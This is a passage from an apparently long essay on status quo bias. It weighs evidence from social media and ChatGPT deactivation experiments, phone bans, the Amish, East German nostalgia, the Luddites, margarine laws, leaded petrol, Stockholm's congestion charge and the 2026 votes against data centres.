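| 1970 | 1981 | 1985 |
| 1990 | 2001 | 1985 |

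Researchers could fit a line to the answers:

year chosen = a + b × year of birth

b is 1 if people pick their own youth and 0 if they all recognise the same good year. A value of 0.8 would mean that people born twenty years later choose a year sixteen years later, so the choice would depend mostly on when the person choosing was born. Researchers should also repeat the survey decades later. If people born in 1970 still chose 1981, they would be attached to their youth, but if they had moved on to 2001, they might just like whatever was a few decades ago.

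Ipsos can't provide this evidence because it offered only 1975 and 2025. Somebody who chose 1975 might have liked 1955 or 1995 even better.

Even if b is close to 1, one generation may be right because it was lucky enough to grow up in the best decade. But its members would have chosen that decade whether or not it was the best, so their choice would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. They would need to give other reasons for thinking it was the best.

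Some people can give such reasons. A woman might want to live late enough to have antibiotics and early enough to avoid social media. That explains why she wouldn't go back to 1900, but it leaves about half a century to choose from and gives her no reason to prefer 1975 to 1985. She could argue for antibiotics and against social media without mentioning a date.

### If Sunday closing came back

It makes sense to try the Double Reversal Test on a particular arrangement from the past, because reformers can restore one more easily than they can bring back a whole year. Many places once required shops to close on Sundays. People who want this rule back often say that it gave everyone the same day off.

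Imagine a town where most people are free at the same time for 20 hours a week. Closing the shops on Sundays would raise this to 26, but the residents oppose it. They wouldn't want fewer shared hours either. A large employer then introduces a shift system that takes away 6 of the hours. The council closes the shops on Sundays to make up for this, which brings the total back to 20, and the residents agree that it was worth doing. Three years later the shift system ends, and the total rises to 26. Should the council now reopen the shops on Sundays?

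If the residents would rather keep the shops closed, they have some reason to think Sunday closing would have been good from the start. If they would reopen the shops, they aren't necessarily biased, because they may be happy with 26 shared hours and want to buy food on a Sunday. Poisoning the water had no such benefit, so the answer there was obvious. Sunday closing affects shopping, wages and weekend jobs as well as shared time, so Nordmann's objection to treating parameters separately matters much more here.

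A simpler test is to suppose that a drafting mistake in a new law brought back Sunday closing for shops, and nobody noticed until the law took effect. Would people act to end it?

This resembles a check described on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as distinct from Bostrom and Ord's two tests. Someone considering a change imagines that it has already happened and asks whether they would change back. For example, a person who can't decide whether to move to another city can imagine already living there and ask whether they would move to the city where they live now.

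Philosophers have applied the same check to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like. They usually assume that most people would refuse to connect. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking whether people would disconnect if they were already connected, and guessed that most wouldn't. Later experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers largely supported their guess.

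A person's answers about Sunday closing can combine in four ways.

| Would bring it back | Would end it if it had come back by mistake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Prefers shops to open on Sundays |
| Yes | No | Prefers shops to close on Sundays |
| No | No | Prefers whatever is in place, or thinks that changing costs too much |
| Yes | Yes | Likes the idea of Sunday closing but wouldn't like living with it |

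So being willing to leave the mistake alone is not enough to support restoration, because once the shops are closed, status quo bias favours keeping them closed. Only people in the first two rows prefer the same arrangement whichever one exists. Those in the last row want whichever arrangement they don't have, so pollsters who asked only whether to bring Sunday closing back would count them as supporters.

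A pollster could ask each half of a random sample a different question, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with the great-uncle's investments. Suppose that 30% of the first half would bring Sunday closing back, and 45% of the second half would keep it if it had returned by mistake. If nobody belongs in the last row, 30% prefer closed Sundays, 55% prefer open ones, and the other 15% go along with whichever is already in place. Sunday closing would then lack majority support even if it were the current rule.

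If the figures were 40% and 60% instead, 40% would prefer each arrangement and the remaining 20% would accept either. Whichever arrangement existed would have a majority, so the majority would not be evidence that it was better. The council would then have a reason to keep the existing arrangement, because changing it would cost something.

Bostrom and Ord suggest that status quo bias may be weaker when people think about economic policy, because they have more experience changing it than changing human nature. Shop hours are a familiar kind of policy, so the gap between the two halves might be small. But many respondents would never have lived with Sunday closing, and could only guess whether they would want it to end.

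## What happened when people gave up something modern

People who have never lived with shops closed on Sundays can only guess whether they would like it, but people who give up something modern for a while can find out what life is like without it. Researchers can then compare them with people who carried on as before. Much of the best evidence concerns social media, because people can stop using it in minutes and many will do so for a modest payment.

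### Leaving alone and leaving together

Economists would normally infer that a student who uses TikTok every day is better off with it, since nobody makes her use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this inference with more than 1,000 American college students. They wanted to know how much students valued using a platform that everyone else was on, and separately whether the students were glad the platform existed.

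The researchers first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked for her price if the other participating students at her university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, including herself. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers said they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers showed that they would accept it. A student who asked for $80 when $50 would have been enough could therefore miss an offer of $60.

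The average amounts in the table are for four weeks and come from a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

| What users were asked about | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the others are asked to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

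About 90% of users wanted to be paid to quit if others stayed. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred that nobody on their campus used the platform. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, and 56% for everyone to leave Instagram.

The average TikTok user would pay $24 for four weeks on a campus where nobody had TikTok, but she would have to be paid $55 to give it up for those weeks while everyone else kept it. If four weeks on a campus without TikTok are worth $0 to her, four weeks with everyone on it are worth −$24, and four weeks as the only one without it are worth $55 less, or −$79. For Instagram, the corresponding values are −$6 and −$53. She opens TikTok every day because using it is better for her than being the only one without it. She would do the same if TikTok's existence made her better off,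 so her daily use is hardly any evidence about whether it does.

Some people stay on social media platforms they wish didn't exist, a collective trap like the one Mackie describes for foot-binding. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

Loss aversion can't explain why users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, because it should have made them ask for money to give up something they already had. A general dislike of phones or technology companies is also an unlikely explanation, because only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps. These answers are therefore better evidence than a poll in which young Americans say they would rather live in the past.

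The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on it and 57% preferred a world without it. The answers needn't match, because a month without an app on one campus isn't the same as a world without it. But no single percentage can be the share of users who are trapped. According to a 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students thought there was about a 45% chance that the joint Instagram deactivation would go ahead. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform, so doubt about the offer probably didn't create the result. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that helps people take time away from social media together, which gives them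 a stake in the finding.

The draft also reports answers to questions about other products, with no real money at stake. Among people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves, 44% would have preferred a world without any of those brands. And 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year rather than every year.

### Weeks without Facebook, Instagram or ChatGPT

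The students were predicting how they would feel, and people can be bad at that. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They reported greater well-being, held less polarised political views and knew less about the news. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than the comparison group, and they put a lower price on having it.

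A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found smaller benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Paying both groups to leave for at least a week made participants less likely to report feeling better merely because they knew they were in an experiment about quitting.

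On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the comparison group. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. The average psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, produces an improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. The improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they had tested. It was larger among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

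People who gave up an app mostly didn't return to what they might have done before it existed. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but their total app time fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The 2018 experiment had found a bigger shift to offline life, but it relied on participants' own reports. Because these participants kept their smartphones, their small gains can't show how they would have felt without the app or the phone.

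If the students' prices are right, leaving while others stay makes the average user worse off by $55 a month, yet people who did so in these experiments felt slightly better. People care about more than their mood, and someone may reasonably pay to keep up with the news or with friends even if it makes her a little anxious. But the people who left Facebook before the 2018 elections valued it less after four weeks without it, so part of their original price probably came from habit or from a mistaken idea of what leaving would be like. Either way, people's unwillingness to quit is weak evidence that quitting would be bad for them.

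Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment with AI assistants, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and those participants also met more people in person. Some said they asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. The two-week group's working time and emotional state didn't change significantly.

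Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. People in that group also said they were using AI much less than the others, but usage records from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. People who have given something up may think they have changed their habits more than they have.

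These results give modest support to people who miss asking each other for help. The participants kept the rest of modern life, and even this small change brought back some of the contact they had lost. But 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9% reported worse or mixed effects.

In all these experiments, almost everyone else kept using the technology. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that such experiments therefore can't settle whether the mass adoption of social media harmed American teenagers. A girl who quits alone may still miss parties that her friends arrange online, see posts that they show her, and be affected by their low moods. Schools and clubs may have come to assume that everyone has an account. Quitting for three weeks also may not undo a habit of comparing herself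 with others that took years to form. Felton concludes that small effects from quitting alone are poor evidence against the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but he doesn't conclude that the claim is true. He recommends experiments that assign whole groups at random, so that friends stop together.

### Schools without phones

Schools can make pupils put their phones away together, at least for part of the day. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools by early 2026. About 40% of the world's education systems had bans by the end of 2024.

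Evidence on whether restricting phones at school helps pupils is mixed. A University of Birmingham study published in 2025 compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which restricted phone use. Pupils at the restrictive schools had no better mental wellbeing than the others. They used their phones less at school but not meaningfully less over the whole week, so they seem to have made up much of the time at home. The schools chose their own policies, and some may have restricted phones because their pupils already had problems, which would hide a benefit.

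In an experiment in India with nearly 17,000 students in higher education, researchers chose at random which students had to hand in their phones before class. Those who did got grades 0.086 standard deviations higher on average, but their overall well-being didn't change significantly.

In both countries, students gave up their phones in class but kept them for the rest of the day. The Indian result supports the view that students concentrated better before phones entered the classroom. Neither result tests the larger claim that young people were happier before smartphones, because the students still socialized through their phones after school.

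### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further by requiring platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Since the rule took effect on 10 December 2025, companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't bring back a childhood without social media. As Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) explain in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account.

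eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, is following families for two years. *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers given before the law took effect with answers given about three months after. The main analysis covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*.

| Children aged 10 to 15, or their parents | Before the law | Three months after |
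|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child says most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says kids without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what others allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent unaware that child used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in what they did offline, and 65% thought the law had made no difference to them. On average, children used messaging services and online games more often than before. Half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age.

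A separate study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), followed 408 adolescents and found no convincing evidence that social media use jumps at 16, when the law's restrictions end. Adolescents just under 16 and just over it should be alike apart from the law, so a sudden jump would suggest that the law was keeping the younger ones off the platforms. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

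That null result doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because Barnes and colleagues planned the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The comparison also has a weakness that follows from Felton's argument. People aged 15 and 16 are often friends, so if the law led the younger ones to post less, the older ones might lose interest too. The law would then have changed both groups but left little difference between them at age 16.

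*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed Australian adolescents over several years, linked more than two hours of daily use to a higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later. The link may not be causal, since unhappy children may go online more. The estimated risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13, but Barnes and colleagues found that daily use in this age group had stayed the same.

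So far the law has removed some accounts but left most children on social media, so its early results show how well it is being enforced but little about whether childhood was better before these platforms. The most hopeful sign for the law's supporters is that fewer children think those without accounts miss out, because fear of missing out keeps children on platforms they would leave if others did too. If accounts keep disappearing, later surveys will be a much better test, though children who have moved to games and messaging still won't have the childhood their parents remember.

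### How the Amish choose technologies

The Amish have avoided some of these problems by deciding together whether to accept a technology before it spreads. They are a Christian group in North America whose Old Order communities are known for their horses and buggies. Each church district, usually a few dozen households, has its own rules, which members discuss and reaffirm before communion twice a year. They ask how a device would affect the family and the congregation, and often let members use it but not own it. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Some forbid a telephone in the house but allow neighbours to share one in a shed.

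A shared rule makes it easier to go without something. A teenager who is the only one in her class without a phone misses invitations, but an Amish teenager whose friends also have no phones gets her invitations in another way. Much like the pledges against foot-binding, the rule lets each family give something up knowing that the others will too.

By common estimates, 85% or more of people who grow up in Amish families choose to stay and are baptized into the church, usually in their late teens or early twenties. This looks like strong evidence that the way of life is good for them, since they know it well and many have tried cars, phones and films before deciding.

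But leaving is hard. Amish children usually finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14, so those who leave have few qualifications. They also move away from most of the people they know, and anyone who leaves after baptism may face shunning. Suppose that 85% would stay if Amish life were better for them than the alternative, and 75% would stay even if it were worse. A decision to stay would then be only weak evidence that Amish life is better for them, with a likelihood ratio of 85/75, or about 1.1. Some may also have learned not to want what they couldn't easily have, as in the adaptive preferences that Elster and Sen describe. The strictest Amish groups tend to keep more of their children than the most permissive ones, which could mean that strict communities are more rewarding, or that their children find it harder to leave.

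Many outsiders admire the Amish, but very few join them. Joining would require them to learn a new language, accept a demanding religion and give up careers, so staying away doesn't prove that they would dislike the life. It does suggest that they long for a slower pace or closer neighbours without the rules that help the Amish preserve these things. The Amish also kept older arrangements and added new devices selectively, rather than restoring a way of life they had lost. Their success is therefore better evidence that a community can refuse a technology than that it could give one up after building its life around it.

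### East Germany after reunification

Researchers can't test a return to East Germany, but they can use surveys to compare what its former citizens say about the past with how satisfied they are now. East Germany was a communist dictatorship until 1989 and joined West Germany in 1990. By the end of the 1990s, Germans had a word for nostalgia about the East, *Ostalgie*. In a 2009 poll by the German institute Emnid, 49% of eastern Germans said the old state had more good sides than bad. Another 8% said life there had been happier and better than in reunified Germany.

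Their satisfaction with their own lives had risen a great deal by then, and it kept rising. Pew Research Center asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The share of people in the former East who chose 7 or higher rose from 15% in 1991 to 59% in 2019. In the former West, it rose from 52% to 64%.

Those figures exaggerate the improvement since communism, because 1991 was an unusually bad year. Factories were closing, and people who had never been unemployed were losing their jobs. East Germans first took part in a yearly German household survey in June 1990. Their average life satisfaction fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale over the following year and took several years to recover. Even in June 1990, the Berlin Wall had already fallen and many people were hopeful, and no comparable survey exists from the years of dictatorship. We can say that easterners became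 much more satisfied after the shock of reunification, but not exactly how much more satisfied they are than in 1985.

Easterners brought some things back. Companies revived East German brands such as Vita Cola, and campaigners saved the hatted figure on East Berlin's pedestrian lights, which later spread to the west of the city. Restoring these things cost almost nothing and didn't require anyone to give up free elections or the right to travel. In a 2019 Pew survey, about nine in ten people in the former East called reunification a good thing.

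An eastern German could therefore miss the old days, think the old state had many good sides, and still not want it back. The complaint behind the longing may be well founded, because secure jobs and easily available childcare were real benefits that many people lost in the 1990s. A government could have tried to protect more of these benefits without restoring the dictatorship. The rise in satisfaction is evidence against restoring the whole old system, but it can't show that those losses were necessary or that people were wrong to mind them.

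## How far status quo bias explains resistance to new technology

Unlike former East Germans, who had lived under both systems they compared, people who oppose a new technology usually have to judge it before it arrives. Others can therefore easily dismiss their opposition as fear of change, but at least four causes can lead to the same petition or riot. One is status quo bias. Another is that people expect to lose income or standing. They may also have good reason to doubt that the technology is safe. Or they may know what it will do and object to that, as the Amish do when they forbid members to own cars.

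How much we can learn from opposition to a technology depends on why people oppose it. People with a status quo bias would oppose a good technology about as readily as a bad one, so their opposition is almost no evidence either way. Opposition from people who would lose their jobs is good evidence that the technology would be bad for them, but perhaps not that it would be bad for anyone else.

| Cause | Who should object | What should reduce the opposition |
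|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | People who would gain as well as people who would lose | The technology becoming normal, even if nobody learns anything new about it |
| Loss of income or standing | People whose trade or position it threatens | Compensation, or other work nearby |
| Reasonable doubt about harm | People who know the evidence, including some with no money at stake | Good evidence that it is safe |
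| Disagreement about values | People who share the value, wherever they live | A change in the technology's design or in what people value |

People may give the reason that sounds best, so asking them for their reasons is not enough. Maria Börjesson, a Swedish transport economist, studied people who call congestion charges (fees for driving into a busy area) unfair to the poor. According to KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, she found that they mostly objected to taxes and to the cost of driving, and weren't the people who worried about low incomes.

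### Breaking machines

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, but the original Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. The stocking makers of Nottinghamshire earned their living on knitting frames, which were over two hundred years old by then, and did not object to machinery itself. They mostly attacked the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy stockings that hurt the trade, and often spared other people's. A mere preference for the familiar would not explain this choice of targets. In Yorkshire, workers who finished woollen cloth by hand broke the machines that were replacing them.

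Economists have better data on the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks. With a horse-driven machine, one worker could thresh as much as five could by hand. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 of these machines.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines before the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. This doesn't yet show that the machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or bought them in places restless for some other reason.

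Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines. These parishes had no more riots than others before 1830, but they had more once the machines had spread. From this pattern, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine led to about 6.4 more riots. Simply comparing parishes that had more machines with those that had fewer gives an estimate of about 0.4.

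The larger figure, 6.4 riots per machine, can't be exactly right. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at that rate would produce about 0.40 riots, more than the actual 0.31. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth also missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in advertisements that mentioned a thresher. The true number of riots per machine must be much lower, but even at the bottom of the range, machines would account for more than half of the riots.

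Lost work explains the pattern better than attachment to old methods. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, each threshing machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the other half. Labourers there were presumably as used to threshing by hand, but they could look for work in a factory. The machines' effect on rioting was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these comparisons as only suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups. But winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed, did not differ.

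The rioters were right about their own interests, but that doesn't show that England would have been better off without threshing machines, which produced the same grain with less labour. Voth told the American Economic Association that a society can adopt such machines and support the people who lose out. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reports that the areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards.

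### Butter against margarine

Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation at Harvard, studied six hundred years of disputes over new technology. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), he argues that people often discuss a new technology in terms of morals, health or the environment without admitting to deeper economic worries. In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, published in The Conversation, he says that people resist losing income, identity, power or their view of the world, rather than newness itself.

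One of Calestous Juma's cases is margarine, which a French chemist invented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. American dairy farmers campaigned against it. By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated its packaging and labelling and seven had banned it, according to Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. In 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year for a licence. Five states later required makers to dye imitation butter pink, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review Calestous Juma's Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016).

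The campaigners had an honest complaint. According to AIER's summary of *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999), a study of the American and Canadian rules, margarine makers often mislabelled their product to compete with butter. Clear labels would have satisfied a shopper who feared being cheated, but the dairy producers also pressed for bans and special taxes. According to Sentient Media, New York's highest court struck down the state's ban because it saw the law as protection for dairies. The 1886 pamphlet *Oleomargarine and Butterine* has chapters on the damage to dairies and the falling price of butter, as well as one on whether margarine was wholesome.

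People also took sides largely according to their interests. *It's Not Butter!*, a paper on the politics of margarine around 1900, explains that labour leaders supported margarine because workers could afford it. Midwestern farmers supported it too, because it became closely tied to Chicago's meatpacking industry. If status quo bias had been the main cause of resistance, we would expect workers who had always eaten butter to oppose margarine as well. The paper also says that the defence of butter grew into a wider criticism of industrial society, so some people probably objected because of their values. But dairy farmers had the most to lose and did the most to get the laws against margarine passed.

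Congress did not repeal the federal margarine tax until 1950, and Wisconsin, the last state with a ban on colouring, kept it until 1967, according to Distillations. Doctors later found that the trans fats in many twentieth-century margarines were bad for the heart. That doesn't vindicate the campaigners of 1886, because the margarine they opposed was mostly beef fat and didn't go through the process that creates most trans fats.

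Juma also says that people resist new technology because of perceptions rather than evidence. This fits the health scares about margarine but not the resistance to threshing machines, because the labourers' losses were real. When people expect to lose something, it makes sense to check whether they will.

### Alarms that were wrong and alarms that were right

Parents who worry about a new medium seldom stand to lose their jobs to it. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how the same kind of alarm has followed novels, radio and smartphones. The public worries about what a new medium does to children, and psychologists are under pressure to study it. But they have no general theory of how media affect the young, so they can't build on research on the last one. Orben explains that research therefore starts over each time, which delays useful policy. The worry then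 moves on to a newer technology before anyone has settled whether it was justified.

This history is a weaker reason to ignore the latest alarm than it seems. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about 95% of harmful media and 80% of harmless ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, so it is poor evidence that a medium is harmful, but it isn't evidence that the medium is harmless. An alarm that fades wasn't necessarily wrong, since people may stop worrying about radio merely because television has arrived.

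Lists of past panics also leave out warnings that proved correct, because people don't call those panics. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound in petrol stopped engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers died of lead poisoning after making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it recommended further study. Leaded petrol went on to damage the brains of children around the world. The United States didn't ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

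An observer in 1925 could have seen that Hamilton and Henderson had good reasons, though not that they were right. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, people were going to breathe it in, and workers had already died. The critics also asked for research that might have proved them wrong. Hardly any of this applied to novels. By the 1970s leaded petrol was the status quo, so any status quo bias would have helped to keep it.

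### Stockholm before and after the charge

The best direct evidence of status quo bias comes from cases where opinion changes once a new arrangement is in place, even among people who haven't learned anything in its favour. Stockholm's congestion charge is a policy rather than an invention, but researchers asked residents nearly the same question about it for seven years.

Stockholm's congestion charge began as a trial in January 2006. Before the 2002 election, the city's mayor had promised there would be no charge, but the Green Party demanded one in return for supporting the national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys of how people would vote on the charge. The figures exclude people who didn't know how they would vote.

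| Survey | Charge in force | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No | 43% |
| 2005, shortly before the trial | No | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | Yes | 53% |
| December 2007 | Yes | 65% |
| 2010 | Yes | 67% |
| 2011 | Yes | 68% |

Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point, so the rise probably wasn't mainly due to the charge working better than people had expected. Traffic into the inner city did fall by about a fifth, and queues shrank by 30% to 50%. But the share of people who believed that the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it was back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high.

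Self-interest can't explain the change either. Support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid the charge, but it also rose among people without a car. Drivers underestimated how much they had adapted. Their reports implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5% to 10%, when private trips had fallen by about 30%. The charge may have been less of a nuisance than they feared, but that doesn't explain why people who never drove into the city changed their minds.

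*The Stockholm congestion charges* (2012) adds that people may stop fighting something they can't avoid and get used to paying for road space as they do for parking. Eliasson also thinks the public came to see the charge as an environmental measure rather than a tax. The share of newspaper articles that were positive rose from 3% to 42% after the trial began. The government later set aside the revenue for a new bypass, which may have won over some motorists.

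Researchers tried to separate these explanations in Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in 2013. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) compares surveys of residents from before and after the charge and concludes that status quo bias was the main reason support rose. None of the rise came from benefits being larger than people expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compares four cities and reaches a similar conclusion. But both studies identify bias partly by ruling out other explanations, so some of what they attribute to bias may have a cause the surveys didn't measure.

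The Stockholm figures give a rough upper limit on the share of people who would have accepted whatever was in place. If only the existence of the charge had changed between 2005 and 2011, and nobody had turned against it, 34% would have wanted it either way, 32% would have opposed it either way, and the other 34% would have gone along with whatever was in place. But support had already fallen by nine points between 2004 and 2005, with no charge in either year, so news and anger at the broken promise could clearly shift opinion too. With 2004 as the starting point, the last group falls to 25%. The true share is probably smaller still, because some people must have changed their minds because of the bypass and the friendlier newspapers.

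The trial ended on 31 July 2006, so drivers were using the roads free of charge again when 53% voted for the charge in the September referendum. People who simply preferred the current arrangement would have voted against it. Perhaps the seven-month trial had been long enough for the charge to feel normal, or perhaps voters had seen its effects and liked them.

People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In the 2006 survey, 29% of all respondents said they intended to vote yes and had become more positive that year. When a new sample answered the same question about 2006 a year later, only 13% said so. Someone who believes they always supported the charge won't see their own change of mind as a reason to doubt their next objection to something new.

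Acceptance isn't automatic, however. In 2014, after paying the charge for more than a year and a half, a majority of Gothenburg's voters rejected it in an advisory referendum. The council kept it, but Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that support there had begun to fall again while it was still rising in Stockholm. New York started charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. City voters had opposed the plan by 56% to 32% the month before, but by March they favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena poll support for congestion pricing keeps rising* (2025). Statewide, though, Siena College (2025) still found in June that 44% wanted to end the toll and 37% to keep it. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) cautions that the pollsters had changed their question, so the wording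 may explain part of the shift.

As with Sunday closing, majority support for whatever is in place doesn't show that it is better. But Stockholm shows that opposition before a change can be a poor guide to how people will feel afterwards, and that many people who dread losing an arrangement never want it back.

### New computer systems at work

Employees often resist when their employer replaces a computer system, and researchers have used status quo bias to explain why. Kim and Kankanhalli (2009), in *Investigating User Resistance to Information Systems Implementation*, surveyed employees who were about to get new company-wide software. Those who expected switching to take more time and trouble were more inclined to resist. Employees resisted less if they thought the change was worthwhile overall or if the organisation supported them through it. Those whose colleagues favoured the change,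 or who were confident they could cope with it, also resisted less, because they expected switching to take less time and trouble.

These results are useful to managers but are weak evidence of bias, because the three weeks an employee might spend relearning her job are a real transition cost. Kim and Kankanhalli took their framework from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who listed such costs, along with loss aversion and other psychological causes, as possible reasons for staying with the status quo. Lee and Joshi (2017) reviewed this research in *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research* and called for researchers to rethink the framework and return to studying the biases themselves.

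Polites and Karahanna (2012) came closer to measuring bias in *Shackled to the Status Quo*. They asked people about their habits with a system they used and about a newer one that could replace it. People with stronger habits tended to show more inertia, meaning that they stayed with the old system even when they knew of better ones. Those with more inertia also thought the new system was harder to use and had fewer advantages. This looks like people justifying what they already do. But Polites and Karahanna surveyed people only once, so some may have stayed with the old system because the new one suited them less.

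An employer could run a stronger test of status quo bias by randomly assigning two equally good systems to two offices, then later offering each office the other system, with training and paid time to learn it. If most employees in both offices refused to switch, the time needed to learn the new system wouldn't be the reason.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. They voted against the data centres on nearly all the measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

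Higher bills from a data centre would be a loss of income, while worries about its effects on water and air are doubts about harm. These reasons are specific and easy to check, more like the warnings about leaded petrol than the alarm about novels. The burdens of a data centre also fall on one town, while most of its users live elsewhere. Juma says people resist more strongly when a few will benefit and many will bear the risks.

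Status quo bias may still have added to the vote. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured a bias that would turn an even split into about 59% for the status quo. A bias that large could decide every measure in a set of evenly divided towns, so the number of defeats is weak evidence about the cause. The margins would be better evidence, because bias alone could hardly turn an even split into 75% to 25%. The towns also weren't a random sample, since people are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where many already oppose a project. Similarly, the Stockholm suburbs that held their own referendums on the charge were ones where polls had already found a majority against it.

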